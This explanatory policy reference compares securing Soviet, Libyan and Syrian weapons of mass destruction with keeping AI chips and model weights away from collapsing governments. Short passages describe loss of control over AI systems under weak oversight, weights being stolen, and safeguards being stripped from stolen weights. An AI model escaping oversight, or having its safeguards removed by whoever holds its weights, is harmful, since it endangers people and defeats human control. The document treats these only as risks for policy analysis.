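# Securing weapons of mass destruction in collapsing states, and whether AI could be secured the same way

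## What does it mean to secure weapons in a collapsing state, and why ask it of AI?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The states that own them normally guard them, but states sometimes break up or fall into civil war. On a few occasions, outsiders have stepped in to remove, secure or destroy the weapons, mainly in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, Libya in 2003–2004 and Syria in 2013–2014. Some researchers now want governments to control advanced artificial intelligence in much the same way, which raises the question of whether outsiders could also keep AI out of the hands of a collapsing government.

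Political crises are fairly common among nuclear-armed states. Ten states are widely believed to have built nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais considers all of them except Israel. He counts four in which a severe crisis affected the security of the weapons or control over their use: France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, with Russia as its successor. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, also covers chemical weapons and lists the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and Syria as states that imploded with weapons of mass destruction. Iraq is a doubtful entry, since inspectors found no active programme there after the 2003 invasion.

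### How control slips

In January 1990, almost two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. The military sent at least three bombers to a nearby airfield to fly nuclear weapons back to Russia. A crowd, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway, and people at the base then heard that armed men were driving towards it. The captain of the lead bomber fired the aircraft's cannon into the concrete and moved the line of fire towards the crowd until the people scattered, and the bombers took off immediately.

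Nikolai Sokov, who tells this story in Sokolski and Tertrais, heard it from a participant who spoke anonymously in 1991, and a second source confirmed the outline. Other reports of attacks around Baku differ on where they happened and which weapons were there. Sokov concludes that normal security procedures will probably fail in such chaos, leaving only the people standing next to the weapons to defend them. He thinks the only sure course is to remove the weapons before events get out of control.

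Rulers and would-be rulers can threaten the security of weapons as much as crowds can. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters got hold of all three portable consoles for authorising a nuclear launch. The chiefs of the strategic forces responded by disconnecting the consoles from the command system.

Political scientists speak of "gambling for resurrection" when a leader who expects to lose power takes a risk, such as starting a war, that a secure leader would refuse. Peace Science Digest explains that such a leader has little to lose from defeat, because they expect to fall anyway, while a win might keep them in office. Statistical studies of whether embattled leaders start more wars have produced conflicting results. The idea also applies to rebels. *Rebel tactics* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2017) uses a formal model to show why rebel leaders may fight on longer than their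 short-term interests justify, especially when their fortunes could swing sharply either way. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, extends the concern to nuclear states, where a collapse might put desperate people in temporary charge of weapons that they could threaten to use or sell.

A "failing actor" here means a government or armed faction that is losing power or territory, and whose leaders may therefore take risks they would otherwise refuse.

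### Removal, securing in place and forced denial

Removal means taking the dangerous thing out of the country. Securing in place means leaving it there under guard, seal or lock. Forced denial means seizing or destroying it without the holder's consent.

Removing weapons or securing them in place usually depends on the holder's agreement. When another state pays for the work and helps do it with that agreement, specialists call it cooperative threat reduction. The original American programme is named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

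Moving chemical weapons abroad is unusual. Until 2013, every state that had declared a chemical stockpile destroyed it at home, usually close to where it was stored. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, assumes that states will do so. Inspectors in Syria could expect to come under fire, and Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction* gives safety and security as the reasons for shipping the country's chemicals out.

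In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found American nuclear weapons in Europe guarded only by a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The discovery led to permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from using the weapon. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, a former White House official, calling for an equivalent for AI. One proposal is the hardware licence, which would let an AI chip run at full capacity only while it holds a valid, renewable permission.

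### Uranium, chips and weights

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons normally use about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the corresponding work under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

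A declared stockpile includes only the weapons a state admits to having, and the state may have more. The last of Syria's roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement* (2014). But Al-Monitor's *Syria unveils plan to eliminate Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that as many as 100 sites still needed inspection in March 2026.

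On the AI side, compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from AI chips, high-end processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the step that uses the most compute. During training, the chips pass vast amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and a large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Running a model takes much less compute than training it.

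Some developers publish their models' weights. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) lists DeepSeek-v4, Kimi-K2.5, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 among these open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run with little or no oversight. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that misuse of such models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

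With cloud access, by contrast, the customer sends requests over the internet to a model, or rents chips, in a data centre that someone else runs. The provider keeps both the weights and the hardware and can close the account.

### Why anyone would want to deny AI to a failing actor

The comparison with weapons is already part of the debate on AI policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by knowing where they are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. Their reasons are that compute largely determines what an AI system can do and that chips are physical objects officials can track. They cite Nunn-Lugar as a precedent, but for the fairly modest proposal that the United States encourage China to safeguard its chips, much as it wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium.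 China has firm control of its territory, and chips would be harder to secure if their holder were collapsing.

Sastry and colleagues take the parallel further and compare training to enrichment, a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. But they note that a group that obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive step, because the training is already done. A bomb design still leaves a group without uranium, and historically the design alone has often not been enough. Klyman and Piliero add that civil and military nuclear work differ in visible ways, whereas the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. In addition, private firms build nearly all the notable models.

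One reason to worry about a failing actor is that it might hand military or cyber operations to systems it cannot supervise. Even armies that are not collapsing already face some pressure to do this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that autonomous weapons are cheap, keep working when the enemy jams communications, and react faster than people. It quotes a Ukrainian commander who said that his side already ran fully robotic operations "without human intervention". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that AI, unlike earlier military tools, can influence what an army decides to do as well as what it is able to do, and that commanders bring it into those decisions because the enemy might be doing the same.

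A government short of officers, money and working radio links would feel each of these pressures more strongly and have fewer people to notice when something went wrong. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that such systems may perform worse in settings that are new to them, and a collapsing front would be extremely unfamiliar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that in cyber operations, a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software may also help attackers exploit them faster. It adds that weak oversight of a powerful system could end in a loss of control, making the system itself a threat. These points seem a reasonable inference from how functioning states and armies behave, but the weapons cases don't test them directly.

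The other worry is that looters or successors could get hold of the AI. They could get the chips by seizing the building that houses them, and they could take the model weights without anyone noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards and use the model for other purposes.

Suppose a government is losing a civil war. It owns a data centre with 4,000 AI chips outside the capital, and its intelligence service has adapted an open-weight model to break into foreign networks and assign targets to drones. Half the engineers have fled. The president orders the rest to let the system pick targets without approval and to use it to attack the power grids of two neighbours that arm the rebels, hoping to force a ceasefire. Nobody left in the building can tell whether the model is following its instructions. Ten days later a militia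 takes the site, but a technician has already crossed the border with the adapted weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Foreign governments that saw this coming might have offered to fly the chips out, let the chips' licences lapse or bombed the building, but none of those steps would have dealt with the copy the technician took.

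Controls on large data centres might not have grounded the drones either. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised military AI can be dangerous even with little compute, which such controls would miss.

### Six conditions

The six conditions below are this reference's own yardstick, drawn from the three weapons cases. No treaty or agency uses the list.

1. Outsiders can find the thing and count it. Uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can measure. Chips do not, although a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites.
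2. It is hard to copy or replace. A state that gives up its highly enriched uranium needs an enrichment plant and time to make more.
3. It has a custodian who consents, and who really controls it. Custody can come down to one person: in April 1961 rebel French officers who had taken Algiers demanded a nuclear device that was ready for testing in the Sahara, and the general in charge of the site, Jean Thiry, refused to obey them.
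4. It has somewhere safe to go. After Baku the Soviet military pulled its warheads out of most of the outlying republics in such a hurry that some depots received more than they could safely hold.
5. Inspectors can check for remnants. In 2026 the UN's disarmament chief said that an OPCW team had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports, about twelve years after the declared stockpile had gone.
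6. A funded body exists to deal with it. Syria's chemicals had the OPCW, with help from more than 30 countries and the European Union.

Three cases cannot show that a missing condition is fatal. The Syrian removal went ahead even though nobody could rule out hidden stocks.

### How far each state had collapsed

When the Soviet Union dissolved, four of its fifteen successor states had nuclear weapons on their soil. Sokov writes that the system guarding those weapons was the last to fall into the general chaos and recovered before the rest of the country, so by mid-1992 Russia's leaders controlled all Soviet nuclear assets or were well on the way to it. Outsiders could work with a functioning military, and Moscow wanted the weapons back.

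In 2003, Libya was a stable dictatorship under sanctions. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, could weigh the offer without facing an attacking army. Libya did not collapse until 2011.

Syria is the only case that comes close to that of a ruler fighting for survival. In its review of the mission, the OPCW calls the elimination of a chemical weapons programme in the middle of a raging civil war a unique undertaking. There is therefore only one case for judging how a failing actor responds to a demand to disarm, and even Bashar al-Assad may not have been on the verge of losing power. He gave up a declared chemical stockpile but kept an army and an air force, and he stayed in power until December 2024.

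## How were Soviet nuclear weapons taken out of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan?

The Soviet Union had between 27,000 and 30,000 nuclear weapons when it dissolved in December 1991. Its strategic weapons, carried by long-range missiles and bombers, were in four of the new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Its tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, were spread more widely. By 1996 the Russian military had moved every warhead in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russia. The United States helped to negotiate the terms and to pay for scrapping the missiles, silos and bombers.

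### The Nunn-Lugar Act

The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears in the US Congress about who would end up with Soviet nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar responded with an amendment to a bill on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate passed it in November by 86 votes to 8, while the Soviet Union still existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, the law let the Department of Defense spend $400 million of its own budget on helping the Soviet Union and its "successor entities" to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to move, store and guard them before their destruction, and to set up safeguards against their spread.

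Opponents called this foreign aid and wanted the money for America's own forces. Some also argued that Moscow would spend whatever it saved on new weapons. Joseph Biden, then a senator, replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Giving equipment instead of cash did not fully answer the objection about new weapons, since a government that is given cranes can spend the money it would have used to buy them on something else.

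A country had to sign an umbrella agreement with the United States before any money could reach it. The agreement set the legal status of American staff and exempted the aid from customs duties and local taxes. The Pentagon and the local defence ministry then signed implementing agreements for particular jobs, each with a spending limit. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's history of the programme, describes five of these for Kazakhstan, including one for up to $70 million to destroy missile silos. The Kazakh ministry had 60 days to specify what it needed, and the Pentagon had another 60 to reply. The aid usually came as equipment, services and training. Ukraine's list included railway cranes, all-terrain vehicles and cutters. Russia received 4,500 armoured blankets and the first of 150 special railcar containers, some of which apparently travelled on the trains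 that fetched Ukraine's warheads. American contractors did some of the work.

Ukraine did not sign its umbrella agreement until October 1993, and Kazakhstan did not sign until December, about two years after the Act. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, published at least six reports on American aid to the region between February 1993 and December 1995. Harahan describes the series as critical of how the Pentagon ran the programme, and in one report the auditors found that the American programmes lacked effective coordination.

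The Russian military had taken the tactical weapons out of Ukraine by May 1992, well over a year before American Nunn-Lugar funds could reach the country.

### Holding a warhead and being able to fire it

Ukraine had far more of these weapons than Belarus or Kazakhstan. In *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the later negotiations, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads there, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine also had some 2,500 tactical warheads.

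Ukraine gradually gained physical custody of the strategic weapons on its soil, meaning that it guarded and maintained them, but it never had operational control, the ability to fire them. Only the Russian president had the nuclear briefcase, which needed a key and a six-digit code to activate the launch system.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to stop a launch, so he asked his specialists for a blocking button. This proved infeasible, so he instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the 43rd Rocket Army, who had agreed not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. No crisis ever tested the arrangement. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), an exchange about her book, the historian Mariana Budjeryn calls it a procedural form of control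 because it depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty.

For almost two years, American officials wrongly assumed that Russian guards stood inside the bunkers that held spare warheads. In autumn 1993 Ukrainian officials told them that the only Russian troops left in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, and Russian officials confirmed that Ukrainians alone guarded the bunkers. Budjeryn had also written that Moscow kept three central depots, but has since corrected this based on a former divisional commander's memoir. Russian officers trusted the Ukrainian guards, whom they knew from Soviet service, but Pifer reports that the Russians had still removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

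It is less clear whom the guards obeyed. Ukrainian officials told the Americans that all these troops had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992, but Harahan, who worked with Mikhtyuk on the history, says that very few rocket officers did. In January 1994 a new defence minister called Mikhtyuk and two of his generals to Kyiv and gave them 15 minutes to decide whether to take the oath. Mikhtyuk took it, but about 900 officers, some 40 percent, chose to leave for Russia and kept working until their transfers came through. If Harahan's account is right, Kravchuk's veto over a nuclear launch had depended, for most of the time it existed, on a general who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

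### Locks, codes and upkeep

Moscow worried particularly about the tactical weapons, because of unconfirmed claims that any field commander could use them. Coded locks, called permissive action links, would have prevented this. Budjeryn wrote in her book that all Soviet tactical weapons had them, but Polina Sinovets, another historian in the exchange, doubts it. Sinovets cites General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate in charge of nuclear weapons and said that Russia's forces were not fully equipped with the locks until 1993. Budjeryn accepts that the question is open but thinks missing locks would have made little difference to Ukraine's decision.

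In March 1992 Kravchuk halted the transfer of tactical weapons, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them. Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they stood, which would have been forced denial. The shipments resumed within about a month. Pifer describes a compromise that allowed Ukrainians to watch the dismantling in Russia. According to Sinovets, however, Ukraine's defence ministry was still under heavy Russian influence and restarted the shipments without the consent of civilian leaders. A former insider told the broadcaster RFE/RL that some chains of command still led to Moscow, and that officers simply obeyed when they heard their leaders had agreed to a shipment. In Washington in May, Kravchuk said that about half the tactical weapons had left, then said the next day that all had left except those of the Black Sea Fleet.

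Historians and officials disagree about whether Ukraine could have taken control of the strategic weapons. During the dispute, senior Russian officers told Time magazine that Ukraine was trying to break the launch codes and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), which presents the views of the legal scholar George Bogden, cites Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months. Harvard's Belfer Center also thinks Ukraine had the scientists and technology to develop the missing pieces fairly quickly. American officials at the time thought that Ukraine might succeed, but that the Russian warnings were overstated.

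Even with the codes, Ukraine would have struggled to keep the weapons working. Shortly after independence, officers of the 43rd Rocket Army told ministry officials that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most. They contained tritium, which boosts the explosion but decays and needs replacing. The officers also said that Ukraine had no test site or Soviet test data, and that its own nuclear infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Budjeryn adds that Ukraine mined uranium but could neither enrich it nor extract plutonium from used fuel, and that it never got beyond a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, later obtained transcripts of the leaders' talks in January 1994, which also indicate that Ukraine lacked the means to maintain the weapons.

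By 1993, a depot at Pervomaysk in southern Ukraine held 240 warheads, about five times its normal load. Mikhtyuk told reporters that Russia had refused to send technicians or parts, but Time reported that Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers service the missiles.

Ukraine might have been able to break the launch codes but not to sustain the arsenal for decades, so both sides of the historical argument could be right. The estimates that breaking the codes would take 6 to 18 months come partly from Russian officers who had a motive to raise alarm, and nobody tested those estimates. Even if the missiles had worked for only a few years, they might have had some value as a deterrent. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in Ukraine's parliament, believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made it safer.

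The codes in Moscow are the closest parallel in this history to a hardware licence on an AI chip, since both let a distant party block the use of something another party holds. If the estimates are roughly right, such a lock might stop a technically capable state for only a year or so. After that, Moscow would have had the advantage because Ukraine could not maintain the weapons alone.

### The bargain

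Ukraine's parliament had promised in July 1990, before independence, not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*, leaders who knew about the arsenal also saw Moscow's central control of it as an obstacle to breaking away. After independence, as relations with Russia worsened, the government wanted something in return for giving up the weapons. It asked what would protect Ukraine once they had gone, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and for scrapping the missiles and silos, and how the elimination would work.

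The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to giving up nuclear weapons but did not settle the terms. Together with Russia, they took over the Soviet Union's obligations under START I, the treaty to reduce strategic weapons that it had signed with the United States in July 1991. The three states also agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The NPT recognises only five nuclear powers and has no category for a temporary owner of nuclear weapons, the status some Ukrainian politicians wanted for Ukraine. In separate letters, the leaders of the three states promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their soil within seven years.

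Belarus and Kazakhstan reached agreement with Moscow fairly quickly. When US Vice President Al Gore visited Kazakhstan in December 1993 and asked about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, President Nursultan Nazarbayev telephoned the leader of parliament and ordered a vote. The deputies approved the treaty within hours, by 238 votes to 1.

Ukraine first tried to settle its terms with Russia alone. In September 1993 Kravchuk met the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, at Massandra in Crimea, a week after Russia's state gas company had cut supplies to Ukraine by a quarter. Kravchuk agreed to give up the warheads in exchange for reactor fuel. Critics in Kyiv attacked the deal, Russia accused a Ukrainian adviser of deleting the word "all" from the promise to transfer the weapons, and the agreement collapsed. In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I with so many conditions, including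 one that limited the cuts to 42 percent of the warheads, that Washington and Moscow both rejected the ratification.

The United States then joined the talks directly. Kravchuk, Yeltsin and the American president, Bill Clinton, signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under it, Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would send fuel rods for Ukraine's power stations. The rods would contain low-enriched uranium equivalent to the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, minus the cost of conversion.

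The warheads and fuel were to move at the same time, so neither side had to deliver everything first. In the first ten months Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Russia's atomic ministry didn't have enough money to begin, so the United States paid it $60 million in advance under a separate contract to buy Russian uranium. Ukraine would also get at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid.

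The presidents made two more promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to finish removing the weapons by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to announce at home because it was much sooner than START I required. Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical warheads, and Russia kept this secret because it feared other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

Kravchuk nearly backed out two days before the signing. Clinton stopped at Kyiv airport on his way to Moscow and told him that backing out would badly damage Ukraine's relations with the United States. Harahan reports that the first train carrying warheads left for Russia about six weeks after the signing. By the end of the year 675 warheads had left, more than three times the required number.

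Ukraine joined the NPT at a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the Budapest Memorandum, signed the same day, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom gave Ukraine the security assurances that the Trilateral Statement had set out. They would respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders, and would not use or threaten force against it or coerce it economically. They would not use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked one of them or an ally alongside a nuclear-armed state. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek UN Security Council action.

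American officials based these assurances on promises the United States had already made elsewhere. They insisted that the document not be legally binding, so that the Senate would not have to approve it. They also avoided the English word "guarantee", which implied the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant only the weaker "assurance". The memorandum does not specify what should happen if a signatory breaks it, as Russia later did.

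The table gives Pifer's figures, except that the last date for Belarus and Kazakhstan comes from the Belfer Center.

| State | Strategic missiles and bombers in 1991 | Joined the NPT | Last warheads gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 single-warhead mobile missiles | 1993 | By 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles with up to ten warheads each; about 40 bombers | February 1994 | By 1996 |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, most with six warheads and the rest with ten; 44 bombers | December 1994 | By 1 June 1996 |

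### Project Sapphire

Besides warheads, the Soviet Union had left nuclear material in factories and laboratories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* recounts that in 1992, Kazakh officials taking stock of what they had inherited found a store of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, left over from a project to make fuel for Soviet submarines. The plant was almost bankrupt and had not paid its staff for months.

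Kazakhstan was about to join the NPT, which would bring in IAEA inspectors, so it had to guard the uranium to international standards or get rid of it. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, approached the American embassy in September 1993. He met a diplomat, Andy Weber, but did not say how much uranium he had or how enriched it was. In December he sent Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos," which was enough for about 20 bombs.

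Washington reacted slowly. An American diplomat's oral history, published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, recalls that officials there did not believe the uranium could be highly enriched. Early in 1994 Nazarbayev allowed Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, to visit Ulba and take samples. In RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, Weber remembers a worker filing a rod of the metal, which threw off sparks. Tests showed that the uranium was about 90 percent enriched. The plant's only defences were a metal fence, a woman who opened the gate and some simple padlocks, and it had no proper alarms. Weber also reported packing crates marked for shipment to Iran, but the crates do not prove that anyone had agreed to sell uranium.

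American officials considered helping Kazakhstan to guard the uranium where it was, but decided to remove it. They also needed to know whether Russia would object. Russian ministries at first said they knew nothing about the material, and Mette later said that Kazakhstan had offered it to Russia, which refused. In June 1994 Gore told the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, about the plan, and Chernomyrdin agreed to it. Kassenova thinks that senior Russian nuclear officials may have forgotten the uranium was there.

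Three C-5s, the US Air Force's largest transport aircraft, flew the team and its equipment to Kazakhstan in October. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists 31 team members, 25 of whom worked for a contractor, Martin Marietta Energy Systems. They had to repack about 2,200 kilograms of material from 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes. The material included lumps of metal, oxide pellets, contaminated graphite and fuel rods that mixed uranium with beryllium, which is toxic. The team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, and filled 448 shipping containers. The uranium itself weighed 581 kilograms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*.

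The Defense Threat Reduction Agency praised the technicians' skill but found serious lapses in secrecy. Some phoned home on the local network, and others discussed classified details in the hotel, where foreigners could overhear them. A plant employee led two of the Americans, who were fortunately wearing respirators, into a building where uranium and beryllium were burning.

Bad weather, outdated forecasts and mechanical faults then held up the aircraft for several days. Once they were on their way, trucks carried the uranium to the airport at three in the morning over black ice, and workers there cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. The first C-5 left on 20 November with half the uranium, and two more left the next day with the rest of the cargo and the team. (The after-action report's summary mentions only two planes, but its day-by-day account describes three.) The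 planes flew nonstop to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and guarded trucks took the uranium on to Oak Ridge. According to the National Security Archive (2014), the plan was to dilute it there into reactor fuel.

The United States had offered $16,000 per kilogram, or about $10 million in all. According to Harahan, Kazakhstan eventually received $15–20 million in cash and goods, including patrol vehicles, computers and $7.7 million of medical equipment. Even the higher figure is only about $1 million per bomb's worth of uranium.

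### What the programme's totals count

According to the senators' foreword to Harahan, by early 2014 Nunn-Lugar had "deactivated" more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroyed more than 2,500 missiles, 1,187 missile launchers, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. It had also neutralised 4,129 metric tons of chemical weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had perhaps 3,500 strategic warheads at most, so more than half of the deactivated warheads must have come from Russia's own forces.

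The foreword does not define "deactivated". Elsewhere in the book, deactivating a missile means removing its warheads, lifting them out of the silo and preparing them for transport to a depot. If the total uses the word the same way, it counts warheads removed from missiles, whether or not they were dismantled.

### How the case meets the six conditions

| Condition | Ukraine's warheads | Ulba's uranium |
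|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find and count it | Mostly | Only because Kazakhstan revealed it |
| Hard to copy or replace | Yes | Yes |
| A custodian who consents and has control | Yes, after two years of bargaining | Yes |
| Somewhere safe to go | Yes, Russia | Yes, the United States |
| Inspectors can check for remnants | Partly | Partly |
| A funded body to deal with it | Yes, though slow to start | Yes, with improvised funding |

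Missile silos and bombers were relatively easy to track because they are large and START I required the parties to account for them. Tactical warheads were harder to track, as Kravchuk's conflicting statements in Washington suggest. Nuclear material was even harder, because the Soviet Union had kept no precise record of how much each facility held. The Americans learned about the Ulba uranium only because its owners wanted to get rid of it.

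Ukraine had the right to watch Russia dismantle the warheads, which protected it against Russian cheating but didn't show that Ukraine had handed everything over. IAEA inspections of the new NPT members offered some check on nuclear material, but much still depended on what officials chose to reveal. Kassenova writes that after Sapphire, Kazakh officials told the Americans about unprotected samples of dangerous diseases and about used reactor fuel containing tons of plutonium.

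Consent was easier to get here than it would be from most failing governments. Ukrainian prices rose by at least 50 percent a month in the second half of 1993, and some foreign observers doubted that the state would survive. But President Kravchuk was not fighting armed rivals for power. Ukraine's leaders could accept several years of reactor fuel and better relations with the West because they expected to be around to benefit, whereas a ruler who might fall within weeks would have much less use for either.

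## Did Nunn-Lugar stop weapons material and expertise from leaking?

The warheads removed from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan went to Russia, which was struggling to protect what it already had. Besides its own warheads, Russia had inherited about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and a bomb can take as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. It also had tens of thousands of scientists in closed cities (towns built around secret military work) and could no longer pay many of them properly.

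The United States mostly tried to secure weapons material and expertise where they already were. It paid for fences, alarms and inventories to protect the material, and gave the scientists grants for civilian research. No large theft or sale has come to light since the mid-1990s. But known thefts had become rarer before most of the new security was in place, so the upgrades can explain only part of the decline.

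### Guarding the uranium and plutonium

Soviet nuclear sites had relied on close surveillance of workers and severe punishment for breaking the rules, and both weakened as the state did. The US Department of Energy began working with Russia on the problem in 1993. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes how the department upgraded a building's security in two stages.

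Rapid upgrades took 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers, and a new rule banned anyone from handling nuclear material alone. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory. Without an accurate inventory, a site might not notice an employee carrying out small amounts.

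The Americans also helped Russia move its material to fewer places and dilute some of the highly enriched uranium. World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced* puts the total diluted at two sites at more than 9.2 tonnes, enough for over 360 bombs. Diluted uranium stays useless to a thief who has no enrichment plant, even if the yearly funding for guards and cameras stops.

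Progress was slow at first. GAO found in an earlier audit that by February 2000 the department had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them, and most of the 113 held only small amounts of material. A year later GAO reported that work was under way on 192 tonnes, but Russian secrecy denied the Americans access to several hundred tonnes more. By September 2006 the department described 175 of 210 buildings, holding about 300 tonnes, as "secured". It had spent $1.3 billion on this work in Russia and other countries. Together with the Pentagon, it had spent another $920 million on securing Russia's warheads, including improvements at 62 storage sites.

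The department used the word "secured" generously. It counted a building as soon as the rapid upgrades were in, and 51 of the 175 were still waiting for the rest. Officials replied that the rapid upgrades alone reduced some risks, but conceded that for most buildings these did not meet all their goals. The list of 210 also left out many buildings at two warhead plants that held hundreds of tonnes of material. Russia refused to let the Americans work there, even on terms that required less access.

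### The thefts that came to light

The first serious case came before any of these upgrades. In 1992 an employee of Luch, a nuclear research organisation in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium over five months. Potter and Sokova (2002) count nine more trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium in the next three years. Luch later became one of the two sites where Russia diluted its uranium.

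Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* describes the theft of about 4.5 kilograms of submarine fuel, enriched to 20 percent, from a shipyard near Murmansk in November 1993. The authorities arrested three people, two of them naval officers, who had kept the fuel rods in a garage for several months while they looked for a buyer. In March 1994 the authorities arrested three men in St Petersburg who had tried to sell about 3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Together, the weapons-grade uranium from Podolsk and St Petersburg came to less than a fifth of the amount needed for a bomb.

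The IAEA has recorded such incidents worldwide since 1993. By the end of 2001 it had confirmed 17 involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to Atomic Archive, more than half of these were in 1993–95 and the rest in 1999–2001. IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released* puts the total at 18 by 2004. The agency later began to sort incidents by motive, so newer figures are not comparable. For 1993–2018, IAEA (2019) lists 12 trafficking cases with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, and puts cases with an unclear motive in a separate group. Most seizures involved only grams, but in some cases there were signs that the seller was offering a sample from a larger stock.

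The IAEA has now recorded 4,626 incidents of all kinds, most of them involving industrial or medical sources or contaminated scrap. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. The last seizure of potential bomb material in kilogram quantities was in 1994.

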